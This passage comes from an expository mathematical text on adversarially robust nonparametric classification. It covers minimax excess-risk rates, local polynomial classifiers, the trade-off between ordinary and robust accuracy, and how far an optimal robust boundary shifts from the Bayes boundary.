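The cost of learning from a sample needs a different hard distribution. Divide part of the cube into small cells and let η be slightly above or slightly below ½ in the middle of each, by an amount δ, with a random sign. A cell of volume V receives about nV examples. If nVδ² is small, those examples are too few to tell which sign is correct, so any learner gets many cells wrong. Choosing δ as large as this allows gives an unavoidable cost of order

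n^(−β̄(1+α)/(2β̄+d))

where β̄ is the harmonic mean of the smoothness in the d coordinates. The best worst-case excess risk over the Bayes error is of the order of this term plus the attack's cost from the table.

In the table, β is the smoothness of η in its least smooth coordinate. If η is smoother in the other coordinates, a learner needs less data, but the error added by the attack is still of the same order, because the attacker can put the whole perturbation in the least smooth coordinate.

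A simple classifier attains these rates. It divides the cube into boxes, fits a polynomial to the labels in each box by least squares, and answers +1 where the polynomial is at least ½. With equal smoothness β in all coordinates, the boxes should have width

max(n^(−1/(2β+d)), ε^(1/(β+1)))

up to constants. The second term is the critical width from the lower bound. Boxes of that size smooth away narrower regions, which would cost more to separate than to ignore. When the task is to estimate a number instead of a label, an attack calls for boxes of width only about ε.

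The box width depends on β, which is unknown in practice. If αβ̄ is less than d, one can set aside about n/log n examples, measure the robust error of many candidate classifiers on them, and keep the best. This preserves the rate. In a test on 569 breast tumour cases with three measurements each, an averaged version of this method had the lowest mean error across 17 attack sizes and 100 random splits of the data.

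| Method | Mean test error |
|---|---|
| Local polynomials with held-out selection | 0.0635 |
| Neural network, projected gradient descent training | 0.0679 |
| Neural network, TRADES training | 0.0701 |
| Nearest neighbours after pruning | 0.0892 |
| Robust one-nearest-neighbour | 0.0961 |

The lead over the neural networks is small, and the 100 splits reuse the same patients.

These rates are for an attacker who adapts to the classifier. Xing and colleagues found in 2021 that a prescribed attack, specified without reference to the fitted classifier, adds only about ε^(β(1+α)) to the error when β is at most 1. With β = 1, α = ½ and ε = 0.01, the prescribed attack adds 0.001 and the adaptive attack 0.032, again without constants. The prescribed attack is only one possible fixed attack, and by the duality theorem for two classes, a better one could force as much error as the adaptive attack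 does against the best classifier.

### When ordinary accuracy must stay optimal

A learner can reach the best rate for ordinary error or the best rate for robust error, but sometimes not both. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* proves this by capping the ordinary excess risk and considering the lowest robust excess risk possible under that cap. It measures both risks against the Bayes error. The theorem covers β ≤ 1 and αβ < 1.

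In one dimension, with β = 1, α = ½ and ε = n^(−1/2), the best ordinary excess risk, without an attack, is of order n^(−1/2). To achieve this rate on every distribution in the family, a classifier has to separate regions as narrow as n^(−1/3). There can be about n^(1/6) of them, and each exposes inputs with total probability of order n^(−1/2) to the attack, so the robust excess risk is of order n^(−1/3). A classifier designed for the attack ignores regions narrower than ε^(1/2) = n^(−1/4). Only about n^(1/8) regions of that width can fit, so the robust excess risk falls to order n^(−3/8).

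With a million examples, the budget is 0.001 and the orders of magnitude are as follows, with all constant factors set to 1.

| Goal | Narrowest regions it separates | Ordinary excess risk | Robust excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary rate | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Best robust rate | 0.032 | 0.0056 | 0.0056 |

The two robust rates differ by a factor of n^(1/24), which is only 1.8 for a million examples and reaches 10 at 10²⁴ examples. Both kinds of excess risk go to zero, because the budget shrinks as n grows. The conflict at this budget is mild, and it concerns guarantees for a whole family of distributions. On a particular distribution, one classifier may be best for both goals, as the sign classifier is for two normal distributions on the line.

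The cap gives a gradual trade-off only in a middle range. If it is below about ε^(β(1+α)), tightening it no longer raises the order of the robust error. If it is above the error that the attack makes unavoidable, the learner already attains the best robust rate.

These rates and the Gaussian ones are relative to different benchmarks. Excess risk over the Bayes error is the excess over R\* plus the gap between R\* and the Bayes error. More data can reduce the excess over R\* but not the gap. Dan and colleagues measured only the excess over R\*, so their excess risk goes to zero at a fixed budget. The nonparametric result also includes the gap, which keeps its worst-case excess risk above zero.

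### How far the boundary moves

Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, measured the cost of robustness by distance instead of probability. Their paper of October 2026 compares the region where an optimal robust classifier answers +1 with the region where the Bayes classifier does. Within any bounded part of the space, no point of either region lies farther from the other region than

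- a constant times √ε if the Bayes boundary is Lipschitz, which allows corners
- a constant times ε if the boundary is smooth.

An earlier bound by Morris and Murray was ε^(1/(d+2)), which is almost uninformative in high dimensions. The restriction to a bounded part is necessary because, in the example with 26 coordinates, both boundaries are flat and pass through the origin at different angles, so the distance between them grows without limit.

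The smooth rate is easy to check in one dimension. At an optimal switching point b, the weighted densities satisfy p₊(b − ε) = p₋(b + ε), as in Frank's procedure. Put the ordinary boundary at zero and let s₊ and s₋ be the slopes of the two densities there. For small ε,

b ≈ ε·(s₊ + s₋)/(s₊ − s₋)

The boundary therefore moves in proportion to ε, unless the slopes are equal and opposite, as they are for two normal distributions of equal variance.

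At a corner in the plane, the designer faces the same choice as with a small region. Cutting off the corner at scale h shortens the boundary by about h, which lowers the probability of an exposed input by order εh. It also gives the wrong answer on an area of order h², where the densities differ by about h, and this adds error of order h³. The two effects balance at h = √ε, which is the critical width ε^(1/(β+1)) for β = 1.

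The results assume that the difference between the two densities grows at least in proportion to the distance from the Bayes boundary. Morris and colleagues also extended them to finite samples, but this requires on the order of ε^(−Cd) examples, with C between 3/2 and 3. In ten dimensions with ε = 0.1, that is at least 10¹⁵ examples, ignoring constants. ChatGPT 5.6 supplied the first proof of a lemma that extends the finite-sample results to attacks such as ℓ∞.

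Morris and colleagues present their result as a response to earlier examples in which no *linear* classifier is both accurate and robust. They argue that if any classifier is allowed, a robust one need only be slightly less accurate. This may seem to conflict with the trade-off proved a month later, which also covers all classifiers.

The theorems are compatible. Near a smooth boundary, moving the boundary by a distance of order ε changes the prediction only where the labels are almost equally likely, so the ordinary excess risk over the Bayes error is of order ε². At corners it is at most of order ε. But wherever the boundary lies, an attacker can move inputs within ε of it to the other side, and these inputs have probability of order ε. A boundary can therefore be nearly optimal for ordinary error while its robust error is noticeably higher than the Bayes error.

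The assumptions also differ. If the densities separate in proportion to distance, the probability that the labels are within t of a tie is proportional to t. In the nonparametric theorem's terms, α = 1 and β = 1, so the attack adds error of order ε, and the conflict between the two learning rates, which requires αβ < 1, doesn't arise. The distributions that produce that conflict have more and more small regions as ε shrinks. Morris and colleagues fix one distribution before letting ε shrink, and their constants depend on that distribution, so their bound doesn't hold uniformly over the nonparametric theorem's family.
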